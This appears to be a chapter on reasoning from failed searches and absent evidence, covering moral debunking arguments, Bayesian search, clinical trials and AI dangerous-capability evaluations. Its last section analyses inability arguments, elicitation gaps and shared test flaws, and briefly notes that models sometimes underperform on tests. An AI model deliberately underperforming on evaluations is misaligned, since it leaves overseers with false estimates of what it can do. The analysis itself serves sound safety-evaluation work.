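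An evolutionary origin isn't enough to discredit a belief, since our ancestors presumably also benefited from doing simple arithmetic and noticing boulders. But it is hard to see how false beliefs about boulders would have helped anyone, whereas on Joyce's account moral beliefs promoted cooperation whether or not they were true. One objection is that evolution can't explain every moral belief, since people in different societies disagree. Joyce's answer, as Sinclair reports it, is to change the pill to one that makes people form beliefs about Napoleon in general, while random events around them determine which beliefs they form. Those beliefs would be no more trustworthy than the ones the original pill produced.

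If all this is right, people should suspend judgment on moral claims. They would have no good reason to believe either that breaking a promise is wrong or that it isn't. In *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals*, Joyce (2013) describes the most promising argument of this kind as a modest attempt to shift the burden of proof, with a conclusion about what people are justified in believing.

Moral *error theory* goes further, holding that all moral statements are false because they imply properties that don't exist, as Morris (2025) defines it in *Morality*, a review of Joyce's 2024 book. The handout explains what an evolutionary argument for error theory would need, using Joyce's example of John, who is paranoid about Sally and would think she was out to get him whatever she did. John's paranoia shows only that his belief is worthless as evidence. To conclude that the belief is probably false,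 his friends also need independent knowledge that Sally is unlikely to be out to get him. They normally have it, because few people are out to get anyone. An error theorist needs an equivalent reason to think that moral obligations are unlikely to exist.

According to the handout, Joyce's reason is a version of an argument by Gilbert Harman, roughly that nobody needs moral facts to explain why people make the moral judgments they do. The handout calls this disappointing. If Harman's argument can show that moral obligations are unlikely to exist, it supports error theory without any help from evolution. *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce’s Morality* describes other premises that Joyce has used, including that the world contains only physical facts and that moral facts would require a kind of responsibility that nobody has. It rejects both. Either premise would support error theory, because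 it would be a reason to think moral claims false, but a person could accept the whole evolutionary story without accepting either.

The main reply to Joyce is that the evolutionary story doesn't even support agnosticism. Perhaps the features that made some behaviour useful to our ancestors are the same ones that make it morally required. In Sinclair's example, an observer judges that it is wrong for Jones to torture a person, partly because the torture causes unwanted agony. Suppose the agony is also what makes the torture wrong. Then if Jones's act hadn't been wrong, it wouldn't have caused agony, and the observer wouldn't have judged it wrong. The judgment would then vary with the moral facts, even though a full explanation of it need not mention them.

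One could object that this assumes what Joyce doubts, that agony makes an act wrong. Someone who took the Waterloo pill could "check" it the same way, by comparing what it made them believe with what they now think happened, and would find it perfectly accurate. Sinclair replies that the burden of proof is on Joyce's side. Describing one possible case in which the evolutionary story is true and a moral judgment is still sensitive to the facts is enough to show that the story doesn't prove moral judgments insensitive to them. This answers someone who claims to have proved that moral beliefs are unjustified, but it is less helpful to people who have already begun to doubt their moral beliefs and want a reason to trust them again.

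Sinclair also denies that a belief is unjustified whenever people can explain it without assuming that it is true. Tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in explaining why anyone believes the sun will rise tomorrow, yet the belief is justified. But past sunrises both explain that belief and are evidence for it. In the torture case, the agony has to both explain the moral belief and be evidence for it, and whether it is evidence is a moral question. Joyce's critics have to rely on at least one moral belief to answer that question, which they can't do if evolution has discredited all moral beliefs.

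## When an unsuccessful search shows that something is absent

When evidence is discredited, a credence returns to its earlier value, but an unsuccessful search usually lowers it below that value, because not finding something that could have been found is itself evidence. Suppose the manager has a credence of 0.30 that whoever took the money hid it in the storeroom. The manager sends the guard to look, and the guard finds nothing. How far the credence should fall depends on how likely the guard was to find the money if it was there.

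### Detection probability

The chance that a search would find a thing if it were there is its *detection probability*, $d$. If the money is in the storeroom, the guard misses it with probability $1 - d$. If it isn't, the guard is certain to find nothing, as long as the guard can't mistake something else for it. The likelihood ratio of finding nothing is therefore $1 - d$, and with a prior of $p$, Bayes' rule gives

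$$P(\text{there} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + 1 - p}$$

Suppose the guard empties every box and shelf, a search that finds the money nine times in ten when it is there. Out of 1,000 storerooms like this one, 300 contain the money, and the guard misses it in 30 of them. The guard also finds nothing in the 700 storerooms without it. So the money is there in 30 of 730 unsuccessful searches, and the manager's credence falls to 0.04, low enough for disbelief on the illustrative threshold. If the guard only glances in from the door, with a detection probability of 0.2, the credence falls only to 0.26, which is too high for disbelief.

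The table shows the results for other priors, and how good a search has to be to bring each prior down to 0.05.

| Prior | After a glance ($d$ = 0.2) | After a thorough search ($d$ = 0.9) | Detection probability needed for disbelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.99 |

When a search might have found something, failing to find it is evidence that it is absent. Scientists often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but taken literally, that is false of such searches. As with the praise missing from James's reference, if finding the money would raise the credence, not finding it has to lower it, because the prior is an average of the two credences that could result, weighted by how likely each one is. With the glance, there is a 6% chance that the credence will rise from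 0.30 to 1 and a 94% chance that it will fall to 0.26.

The opposite slogan, that absence of evidence *is* evidence of absence, is also misleading. A glance into the storeroom that finds no money is evidence that the money isn't there, but far too little to justify believing that it isn't. If nobody has looked, $d$ is 0 and the lack of evidence changes nothing. People who repeat the usual slogan are mostly warning against jumping to a conclusion, often with good reason.

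The manager must also consider that the guard may not have searched at all. Even if a real search couldn't have missed the money, a 15% chance that the guard didn't search would leave the credence at 0.06. Repeating a search helps only if the new attempt can succeed where the old one failed. Ten independent glances would find the money 89% of the time if it were there, so finding nothing would lower the credence to 0.04. But ten glances are no better than one if a filing cabinet blocks the view from the door.

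False alarms also weaken the evidence. Suppose a dog trained to smell banknotes barks in 90% of rooms with hidden money and in 50% of rooms without any. If it doesn't bark, the ratio is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, which lowers the credence only to 0.08.

### Nets and fossils

Some searches look thorough but could never have found their target. The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined someone who studies sea life using a net with two-inch holes and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. Casting the net a thousand more times wouldn't support this conclusion any better.

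Fossil hunting has a low detection probability. If two species share an ancestor and evolved gradually, animals intermediate between them once existed. But few animals leave fossils, and people have dug up only some of those. Suppose the chance that someone would have found an intermediate fossil by now is 2% if the species share an ancestor and 0.02% if they don't. Finding one has a likelihood ratio of 100 and raises a credence of 0.50 in common ancestry to 0.99. Not finding one has a ratio of about 0.98 and lowers the credence to 0.495. So a biologist can consistently treat a discovery as strong evidence for common ancestry and a gap in the fossil record as almost no evidence against it.

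The biologist will usually have found something, though. If the dig turned up other fossils, the biologist should consider what they are like, not just that none was intermediate. Those fossils might even be evidence for common ancestry.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that missing evidence counts only when researchers could have strongly expected to find it. Brewer argues that researchers who study the distant past can rarely expect this, but are still right to appeal to missing evidence because it gives them a way to start investigating related assumptions. The objection works only against a view stricter than the formula, which doesn't require a high detection probability and gives even a poor search a little weight. Brewer's proposal fits well with the formula, because one assumption worth investigating is whether the evidence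 would have survived, and the answer helps researchers estimate the detection probability.

### Ghosts, drugs and a staff picnic

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare two arguments from ignorance. The argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't is terrible, but the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects may be quite good.

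Hahn and colleagues argue that the strength of an argument from ignorance depends on the prior probability and the quality of the test. Suppose a drug has a 0.50 chance of being toxic, and a test detects 70% of toxic drugs and gives a false alarm for 5% of safe ones. After a positive result, the probability that the drug is toxic is 0.93. After a negative result, the probability that it is safe is only 0.76. The positive result is more convincing because the test misses toxic drugs more often than it gives false alarms, a pattern Hahn and colleagues say is common in practice. If the test detected 95% of toxic drugs and gave false alarms for 30% of safe ones, a positive result would make toxicity 0.76 probable and a negative result would make safety 0.93 probable, so the argument from ignorance would be stronger.

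Hahn and colleagues discuss the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. They think it fails because people have no test that would reliably detect ghosts, and because ghosts are improbable to begin with. Without such a test, nobody could prove that there are no ghosts even if there aren't any, so the lack of a proof is no reason to believe in them. Some philosophers say instead that the argument fails because it shifts the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reply that this names the mistake without explaining it. Missing evidence is sometimes a good reason to believe something, and a critic still has to explain why it isn't one here.

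An argument with the same form as the ghost argument can be good. Suppose the organizer of a staff picnic concludes that Smith is coming because he hasn't said he isn't. If nobody has replied to the invitation, this is no evidence that he is coming. If everyone has replied, it shows that he is. If only some people have replied, it is some evidence, just as searching part of a storeroom without finding an item is some evidence that the item isn't there. If 80% of the people who will stay away have already said so, a credence of 0.50 that Smith will stay away should fall to 0.17.

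Hahn and colleagues tested whether people reason like this by giving 72 students short arguments about a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and a newspaper archive. The students rated how convincing each argument was out of 10. Arguments of the ghost form, such as that a book must be on the shelf because the catalogue doesn't say it isn't, averaged 3.36. But the library argument of this form averaged 6.16, higher than the 4.0 for arguing that a book was *not* there because the catalogue didn't say it was. Only 18 students rated each version, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the students clearly weren't rejecting arguments just because of their form.

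### Looking for arguments and not finding any

People search for arguments as well as objects. Eva and Hartmann (2017) prove in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* that not having found a good argument for a claim can count against it. In one of their examples, someone leaves a fan on overnight because there is no good reason to think it is dangerous.

Let $H$ be the claim that leaving the fan on is dangerous, and let $F$ be the fact that its owner hasn't found a good argument for $H$. Let $Y_i$ mean that exactly $i$ good arguments for $H$ exist, whether or not the owner has found them. Write $y_i$ for the probability of $Y_i$, $h_i$ for the probability of $H$ given $Y_i$, and $f_i$ for the probability of $F$ given $Y_i$. The theorem has four basic conditions:

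- The owner isn't certain how many good arguments there are, so every $y_i$ is less than 1.
- Extra arguments never make the claim less probable, so $h_i$ never falls as $i$ rises.
- Extra arguments never make it more likely that the owner has found none, so $f_i$ never rises as $i$ rises.
- If the owner knew how many good arguments there were, having found none would make no further difference to the probability of $H$.

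The arguments must also make some difference, meaning that there are two possible numbers $i < j$ with $h_i < h_j$ and $f_i > f_j$. The preprint has $i > j$, which must be a slip, since $f_i$ couldn't then be greater than $f_j$.

The proof is short. Because of the last condition in the list, the probability that $H$ and $F$ are both true is the sum of $y_i h_i f_i$ over all $i$. The probability of $H$ is the sum of $y_i h_i$, and that of $F$ is the sum of $y_i f_i$. So

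$$P(H \wedge F) - P(H)P(F) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sum_j y_i y_j (h_i - h_j)(f_i - f_j)$$

This quantity is the covariance of $h$ and $f$, which is negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. If $h_i$ is greater than $h_j$, then $f_i$ is no greater than $f_j$, so no term in the sum is positive. The pair that differs in both $h$ and $f$ contributes a negative term, so the sum is negative. Dividing by $P(F)$ shows that $P(H \mid F)$ is less than $P(H)$.

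Here are some invented figures for the fan, with two different searches.

| Good arguments that exist | Probability | Chance that the fan is dangerous | Chance of finding none in a quick search | Chance of finding none in a careful search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Before searching, the owner has a credence of 0.12 that the fan is dangerous. Finding nothing lowers it to 0.07 after a quick search and to 0.03 after a careful one.

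No search for arguments could lower the fan owner's credence below 0.02, the credence the owner would have if certain that there were no good arguments. This limit matters more than the theorem for deciding when to disbelieve a claim. Fans that start fires leave burnt fans and fire reports behind, so the claim about the fan is improbable if nobody has a good argument for it, and the owner can come to disbelieve it by searching. But someone who was certain that there was no good argument that the number of stars in the universe is even should still have a credence of about 0.50 in that claim, so they couldn't reach disbelief however long they searched.

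The theorem also doesn't determine how far the credence should fall. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) discuss this problem for a very similar theorem in *The No Alternatives Argument*. They show that scientists who look hard for alternatives to a theory and find none gain some reason to trust it. In their example, particle physicists were confident of the Higgs mechanism before experiments could test it, partly because nobody had found another theory that fitted the data. But the failure to find an alternative might instead show that the problem is too hard for current scientists. Similarly, a person who finds no good argument for a claim may have learned mainly that they are bad at finding arguments.

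Dawid argues in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that the priors needed for a significant effect are plausible in a successful research field. Physicists can look at how often their earlier theories passed later tests. Dawid and colleagues admit that philosophical theories have no such record, so it is much harder to say how much the lack of an alternative, or of an argument, should count in philosophy.

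### Hanson's argument about God

Eva and Hartmann consider the objection that the same reasoning works against the negation of any claim. If the fan's owner hasn't found a good argument that the fan is safe either, the owner's credence that it is safe should also fall. With the stars, the two effects cancel exactly. Eva and Hartmann accept that this restricts the argument, because anyone who counts only the missing arguments on one side is ignoring part of the evidence.

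They make an exception for people who have beliefs about possible arguments for a claim but none about possible arguments against it. This exception is hard to accept as it stands, because someone who has never considered what could be said against a claim should do so, and shouldn't get to draw a stronger conclusion because of the oversight.

The philosopher N. R. Hanson offered a better defence. He regarded the lack of a good argument for God's existence as a good argument against it, and he thought that claims about existence are special. When people say that green goblins have been proved not to exist, they normally mean only that there is no good reason to suppose they do. If so, there are no separate arguments against goblins to look for, and anyone who has examined the case for them has examined all the relevant arguments.

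Hanson is probably right that finding no evidence of goblins is a reason to deny they exist, because a population of goblins would leave footprints and bones, while their absence would leave no particular trace. But like Gutting's "no arguments argument", this reasoning works only for things that would probably have left evidence, so it isn't a reason to deny that there is an undiscovered bird in the Amazon. The "strong agnostic" in *Weak Agnosticism Defended* is right to reject it as a general rule. Hanson's argument also requires that there be no independent arguments against God, but Draper's argument from good and evil is one if it works.

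Brandon (1998), in *What's Wrong with God?*, points out that Hanson's argument requires a person to have examined the reasons people give for believing in God. That would put God in the same position as phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released, which they took seriously and gave up after investigating it. Brandon is more interested in the bolder view that God, like Santa Claus, was never worth investigating, though he isn't convinced that this is the right attitude to theism. In terms of the formula, someone can disbelieve in Santa Claus because of a low prior, however well anybody has looked, while disbelief in phlogiston depends on a good search.

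### Trials that find no difference

A clinical trial is a search for a difference between treatments. By convention, its result is statistically significant if equally good treatments would produce a difference at least as large less than 5% of the time. A trial's *power* is its chance of a significant result if the treatments really differ by a given amount. Power is therefore a detection probability, and the 5% is the false alarm rate.

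Doctors often call a trial without a significant result "negative". Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, object that this label wrongly implies that the trial has shown there is no difference. In one of their examples, a trial compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, a procedure for sealing bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they used 100. The trial had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile.

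The study had only a 5% chance of detecting a worthwhile difference, the same as its rate of false alarms. A non-significant result was therefore 95% likely whether or not there was such a difference, so by itself it had a likelihood ratio of 1. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of differences compatible with the data) included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

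Many researchers regard a power of 80% as adequate. A non-significant result is then about 0.21 times as likely if there is a difference as if there is none (0.20/0.95). That would lower a credence of 0.50 in the difference to 0.17, which is low enough to doubt it but not to disbelieve it.

Most of the "negative" trials that researchers have checked were much weaker than this. *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size* (Freiman and colleagues, 1978) re-examined 71 of them. Of these, 67 had more than a 10% chance of missing a treatment that improved results by 25%, and 50 had more than a 10% chance of missing a 50% improvement. In 34, the data were compatible with a 50% improvement. Doctors had labelled many treatments no better than the alternative without a fair test.

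Moher, Dulberg and Wells (1994), in *Statistical Power, Sample Size, and Their Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found little progress in three leading journals between 1975 and 1990. Of 70 negative trials with a simple design, only 36% had at least 80% power to detect a 50% difference, and 16% had that much power to detect a 25% difference.

Small trials can be misleading even in large numbers. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Only five had significant results, but all 24 together showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Someone who counted 19 failures against five successes would have drawn the wrong conclusion, and Altman and Bland think the lack of significant results delayed doctors in recognizing the value of one of these drugs, streptokinase.

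They also worried about harms. In 1995 there was no clear evidence that mad cow disease could spread to people, and they asked whether that should reassure anyone. The following year, British government advisers concluded that mad cow disease was the most likely cause of a new and fatal brain disease in people.

### How small is too small to matter?

A trial can show that any effect a treatment has is too small to matter, if the researchers specify the smallest effect that would matter. Statisticians call this the smallest effect of interest. The data will always be compatible with some tiny effect, so no trial can show that a treatment has exactly none.

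An *equivalence test* uses this cut-off, $\Delta$. An ordinary significance test is used to reject a difference of zero, whereas an equivalence test is used to reject every difference of $\Delta$ or more, in either direction. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against a difference of $+\Delta$ and one against $-\Delta$, and to require both to be significant at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$.

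Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022), in *A review of high impact journals*, discuss a trial that couldn't rule out the improvement it was designed to detect. The trial gave 230 people with chest pain either a procedure to open a narrowed artery or a placebo procedure. Those who had the real procedure could exercise for 16.6 seconds longer than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9 seconds shorter to 42.0 seconds longer. The trial's abstract concluded that the procedure didn't increase exercise time by more than a placebo. But the researchers had designed the trial to detect a 30-second improvement, which is well inside that interval. Even the 90% interval, which would run from about −5 to 38 seconds, includes it.

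The trial therefore neither showed an effect nor ruled out a worthwhile one. If a larger trial had produced a 90% interval from 2 to 12 seconds, it would have shown that the procedure had some effect, but less than the 30 seconds the researchers were looking for.

Hemming and colleagues examined 50 trials with non-significant results, published in leading journals from 2017 to 2020. The abstracts of 28 trials concluded that the treatments did not differ, and only one abstract clearly said that the result was inconclusive. Decades of warnings from statisticians seem to have had little effect on how researchers write their conclusions.

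Researchers who choose an equivalence test's $\Delta$ after seeing the data can make almost any treatment look useless by setting it high enough. Even an honest choice can be controversial. *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) criticizes a trial that declared the removal of children's adenoids ineffective against further ear infections. The trial's confidence interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk. The researchers had been looking for a 25% reduction, and may have thought that anything less wouldn't justify an operation. But some parents would want an operation that spared 18 children in every 100 another infection. As with the vaccine for children and monkeys, the right cut-off depends on who is deciding and what they have to lose.

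### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose a surgeon has done a new operation 100 times without a death. This record is a search for a dangerous death rate, and the higher the rate, the more likely the search is to detect it. If the true rate is $r$ and the operations are independent, the chance of no deaths in $n$ operations is $(1-r)^n$. At a rate of 1%, the chance of no deaths in 100 operations is 37%, so the record is weak evidence against that rate.

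To find an upper limit, statisticians look for the rate at which such a good record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the *rule of three*, if an event hasn't happened in $n$ independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 operations. For the 100 operations, the limit is 3%. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 operations without a death. The rule also assumes that future patients will be like past ones, so 3,000 operations on healthy young adults would be weak evidence about the risk to frail 80-year-olds.

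A 95% confidence limit isn't the same as a credence of 95%. Suppose a surgeon starts out 80% confident that an operation kills 3% of patients and 20% confident that it kills none. After 100 operations without a death, the surgeon should still be 16% confident in the 3% rate. Someone who started at 10% would end below 1%. The rule of three gives both of them the same limit because it leaves out what they believed beforehand.

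*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including that information, and warns that using the upper limit to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. *The First Positive* gives the example of a test for a rare condition that had produced no false positives in 13,000 results. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000. At that rate, only 1.7% of positive results would be correct, because so few people have the condition. If the rate is zero, every positive result is correct. A doctor who assumed the highest rate to be cautious would tell patients that their positive results were almost certainly wrong.

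## What a failed test shows about an AI model's abilities

When an AI developer tests a model for a dangerous ability and doesn't find it, the model may lack the ability, or the test may have missed it.

The safeguards a company adds can depend on whether a failed test shows that its model lacks an ability or leaves that uncertain. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies on severe risks from their models. Nine of the policies set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a company has committed to stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to help people with only basic scientific training make a biological weapon. A company that judges its model to be below the threshold doesn't have to add the safeguards.

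Researchers call the reasoning from "the model failed our tests" to "the model can't do it" an *inability argument*. It is usually part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, long used in nuclear power and aviation, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out a standard version. A red team, whose job is to look for ways to misuse the model, works out how people could cause serious harm with it if nothing restricted them. The team then designs tasks that the model would need to be able to do for those plans to work, and the model fails them even after extra training. The argument also assumes that this training reliably brings out the model's abilities, that the model won't become able to do the tasks later, and that the red team thinks of harmful strategies about as well as real users do.

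With one addition, about the number of attempts, the premises come to this:

- The tests stand in for the real task.
- The evaluators brought out the best performance the model can give.
- The model was trying.
- Users won't later add tools or training that make it better at the task.
- The model had enough attempts, on enough tasks.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) gave an early statement of the limits of this reasoning in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, so success sets a lower bound on its abilities. But they think failure can't set an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model. They conclude that a failed test isn't strong evidence that an ability is missing. This is too sweeping for every test, since the strength of the evidence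 depends on how likely the test was to find the ability if the model had it.

### One failed test

Suppose a developer has a credence of 0.30 that its new model could help a novice break into a power company's computers. The developer's test detects this capability 60% of the time, and 5% of models without it pass anyway, perhaps because they saw the answers during training. These figures are invented. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have the capability, and 120 of those fail the test. Of the 700 without it, 665 fail. So 120 of the 785 models that fail have the capability, and the developer's credence should drop to about 0.15. That is low enough to doubt that the model is dangerous, but it is three times the illustrative threshold for disbelief.

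If the model had passed, the credence would have risen to 0.84. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 12, while a failure has a ratio of about 0.42, which is only as strong as a ratio of 2.4 in the other direction. A pass is stronger evidence because it has few other explanations once the evaluators have ruled out cheating and grading errors. If the model did the task, they don't have to show that they used the best possible prompts or that the model was trying. A failure is informative only to the extent that all five premises hold.

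A respectable test can therefore easily have a detection probability as low as 60%. If the five premises are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is $0.9^5$, or 0.59. For one failure to lower the developer's estimate from 0.30 to 0.05, the test would have to detect the capability about 88% of the time, so each premise would need a probability of about 0.975.

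In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) break an inability argument about cyberattacks into smaller and smaller claims, each with its own evidence. They treat each claim as true if the evidence supports it, but suggest that assigning probabilities to the claims and combining them would be more accurate. They also list "defeaters", or ways the argument could fail. Most of these are undercutting evidence in Pollock's sense. If a developer discovers that its evaluators used poor prompts, it has less reason to think the model lacks the capability, but no new reason to think the model has it.

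### Proxy tasks

It would be too dangerous to test whether a model would help a novice attack a power company by letting a novice try, so evaluators use *proxy tasks* instead. These are safe to run, and evaluators expect them to be hard for a model that couldn't help with a real attack. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the proxies are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters.

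Evaluators can support their choice of proxy by asking experts whether the exercises involve the same steps as a real attack. They can also measure how well people of different skill levels do on the exercises using only internet search. The template uses such measurements to set the pass mark at roughly the point where the model could bring a novice up to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. But volunteers in an experiment may be less determined than real attackers. Goemans and colleagues also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on, and recommend that outsiders check the choice.

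If a proxy task is easier than the real one, failing it is strong evidence that the model can't do the real task, while passing it is only weak evidence that the model can. Failing a proxy that is harder than the real task shows very little. Goemans and colleagues tell developers to start with the simplest ways of causing harm, because a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage anything more sophisticated.

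This works only if the evaluators have thought of the simple ways. A model that can't find flaws in software might still write an email that persuades an employee to hand over a password. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators may overlook whole categories of threat, especially if models turn out to be good at things that people find hard. Like Eddington's net, a test of the wrong ability misses the same things however often it is used. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) can produce the same score every time while leaving out much of what it was meant to cover.

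Many benchmarks have this kind of problem. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half relied on a disputed definition of what they were measuring or gave no definition, and nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. The review covered benchmarks of all kinds, so developers' tests for dangerous capabilities may be better. Developers could check those tests with the method in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examines whether scores on 56 benchmarks, including safety ones, agree when the benchmarks test the same thing and differ when they test different things. A hacking test that ranked models in the same order as a test of general knowledge, and in a different order from other hacking tests, would be a bad basis for an inability argument.

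Success on a proxy is also limited evidence that a model can do real work. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's software tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, a lower rate than a time horizon like Opus 4.6's would suggest. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users.

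In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such figures that benchmarks badly mislead people about what AI can do now. Naam partly blames benchmark designers' preference for tasks that a computer can mark, which are tidier than real work. That seems right, though OpenAI's figures are also rising fast, from 23% in March for the same length of task. If models generally do worse on messy real work than on tidy tests, a failed test should be slightly stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a model that fails the tidy test is even less likely to succeed outside it.

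### Elicitation

*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and training that evaluators use to get a model's best performance, and it can change a test result greatly. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, could exploit only 5% of a common type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better *scaffolding*, the software that connects a model to tools and lets it work in steps, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt. The first score had understated the model's ability by a factor of 14.

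*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about a testing set-up unless it comes with an account of the elicitation. It cites METR's work on autonomous tasks, where changes in elicitation made more difference than switching to another version of the model. *Position* (2025) calls for evaluators to base their tests on an explicit theory of capability. It says they should state what they assume about how ability produces scores, then treat the move from scores to ability as an inference with its own uncertainty. Small changes to a test, even ones not designed to confuse the model, can alter its results considerably.

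Evaluators have no obvious place to stop when trying to get better performance from a model, because there will always be some way to improve it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this point and proposes aiming for the performance that a motivated bad actor could get with comparable effort. On this definition, "the model can't do it" means "nobody we are worried about could get the model to do it", which is a much easier claim to support. Two evaluators could therefore report different things about one model without disagreeing, if one is worried about amateurs and the other about governments.

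Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse in this sense, provided that evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Evaluators have some advantages, since they can work with a version of the model that has had no safety training and can *fine-tune* it (train it further on examples of the task). But they lose much of this advantage if someone steals the model or the developer lets people download it. Governments may also have better examples to train on than evaluators do, such as private lists of software flaws. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that evaluators were failing to bring out models' full abilities or overlooking important threats.

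The best evidence of good elicitation is a record of what the evaluators tried. Goemans and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep improving the prompts, tools and training on a set of practice tasks until further work makes little difference and the model no longer fails for silly reasons, such as misusing a tool. Outsiders should then read the records of individual attempts. Such a record doesn't prove that no better method exists, but it rules out many reasons a capable model could have failed. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared commit to bringing out a model's full capabilities, so a reader can't assume that a developer has done this work.

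Evaluators also need the model to have been trying. Models sometimes underperform on tests, and a capable model can then score low even if the tasks are perfect and the tools are excellent.

### Three tests with one flaw

A developer who isn't satisfied with a credence of 0.15 can run more tests. If the model fails three in total, each with the same 60% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, and the tests' errors are independent, the credence falls to 0.03. By the illustrative threshold, the developer can now disbelieve that the model has the capability.

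But tests of one model are rarely independent. The same team may run all three with the same scaffolding, and if that scaffolding is bad, a capable model will fail all three. Suppose there is a chance $q$ that the tests share a flaw that makes a capable model do no better than an incapable one. The table shows how much the extra tests add when each test's overall detection rate is held at 60%.

| Chance of a shared flaw | After one failure | After three failures | Lowest possible, however many failures |
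|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In the bottom row, a capable model fails only because of the shared flaw, so the second and third tests add nothing. The middle rows are more worrying. Three failures leave the credence above 0.05 even when a developer is 90% sure that the tests have no common flaw and might therefore feel entitled to treat them as independent.

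The last column follows from Bayes' rule. As failures accumulate, they eliminate the possibility that a capable model with working tests was unlucky each time. What remains is the possibility that the model is capable and the tests share a flaw, so the odds that it is capable can't fall below

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times q$$

If $q$ is 0.20, the odds are about 0.086, or a credence of 0.08. A hundred more failures wouldn't justify disbelief. The developer would do better to look for the flaw, for example by giving the model to a second team that uses its own tools.

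Tests of different kinds also share fewer flaws. Goemans and colleagues distinguish automated tests, where the model works on its own, from experiments where people use it to complete tasks. Bad scaffolding could spoil an automated test without affecting people who talk to the model directly, while unmotivated volunteers would spoil only the experiment with people. One failure of each kind may therefore be better evidence than three automated failures. Some flaws could still affect both kinds. For example, a team worried about the wrong kind of attack will design both tests around the wrong task.

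### More attempts and better tools

A capability can be dangerous even if a model rarely manages to use it. If a model succeeds at a task once in every 50 attempts on average, evaluators who stop after ten attempts have an 82% chance of seeing only failures and missing the capability. By the rule of three, they would need about 150 failures in a row to put an upper limit of 2% on the success rate. GPT-4 Turbo's score in the Naptime experiment rose from 71% to 100% when the model could make several attempts at each flaw.

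How low the success rate has to be depends on how much each failure sets the attacker back. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can let a model try thousands of times, and will know when it succeeds. But a success rate of 2% is little help to someone who needs the model's advice to be right the first time because each mistake uses up scarce materials. Readers of an evaluation need to know how many times the model tried, not only that it failed.

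Attackers may also have better tools than the evaluators did. Evaluators test a model over a few weeks, but people may use it for years, during which others will publish new scaffolding and training methods. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model which narrowly fails at every part of a task might learn the missing parts from material a user provides. So the claim that users won't improve the model is a forecast that test results cannot establish.

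A developer can depend less on this forecast by setting a cautious threshold. If the model fails even at tasks well below the dangerous level, it can improve somewhat without reaching that level. But as with the margin in an equivalence test, somebody has to decide how big the margin should be. A margin that allowed for a doubling in performance would have been far too small for the jump from 5% to 71%.

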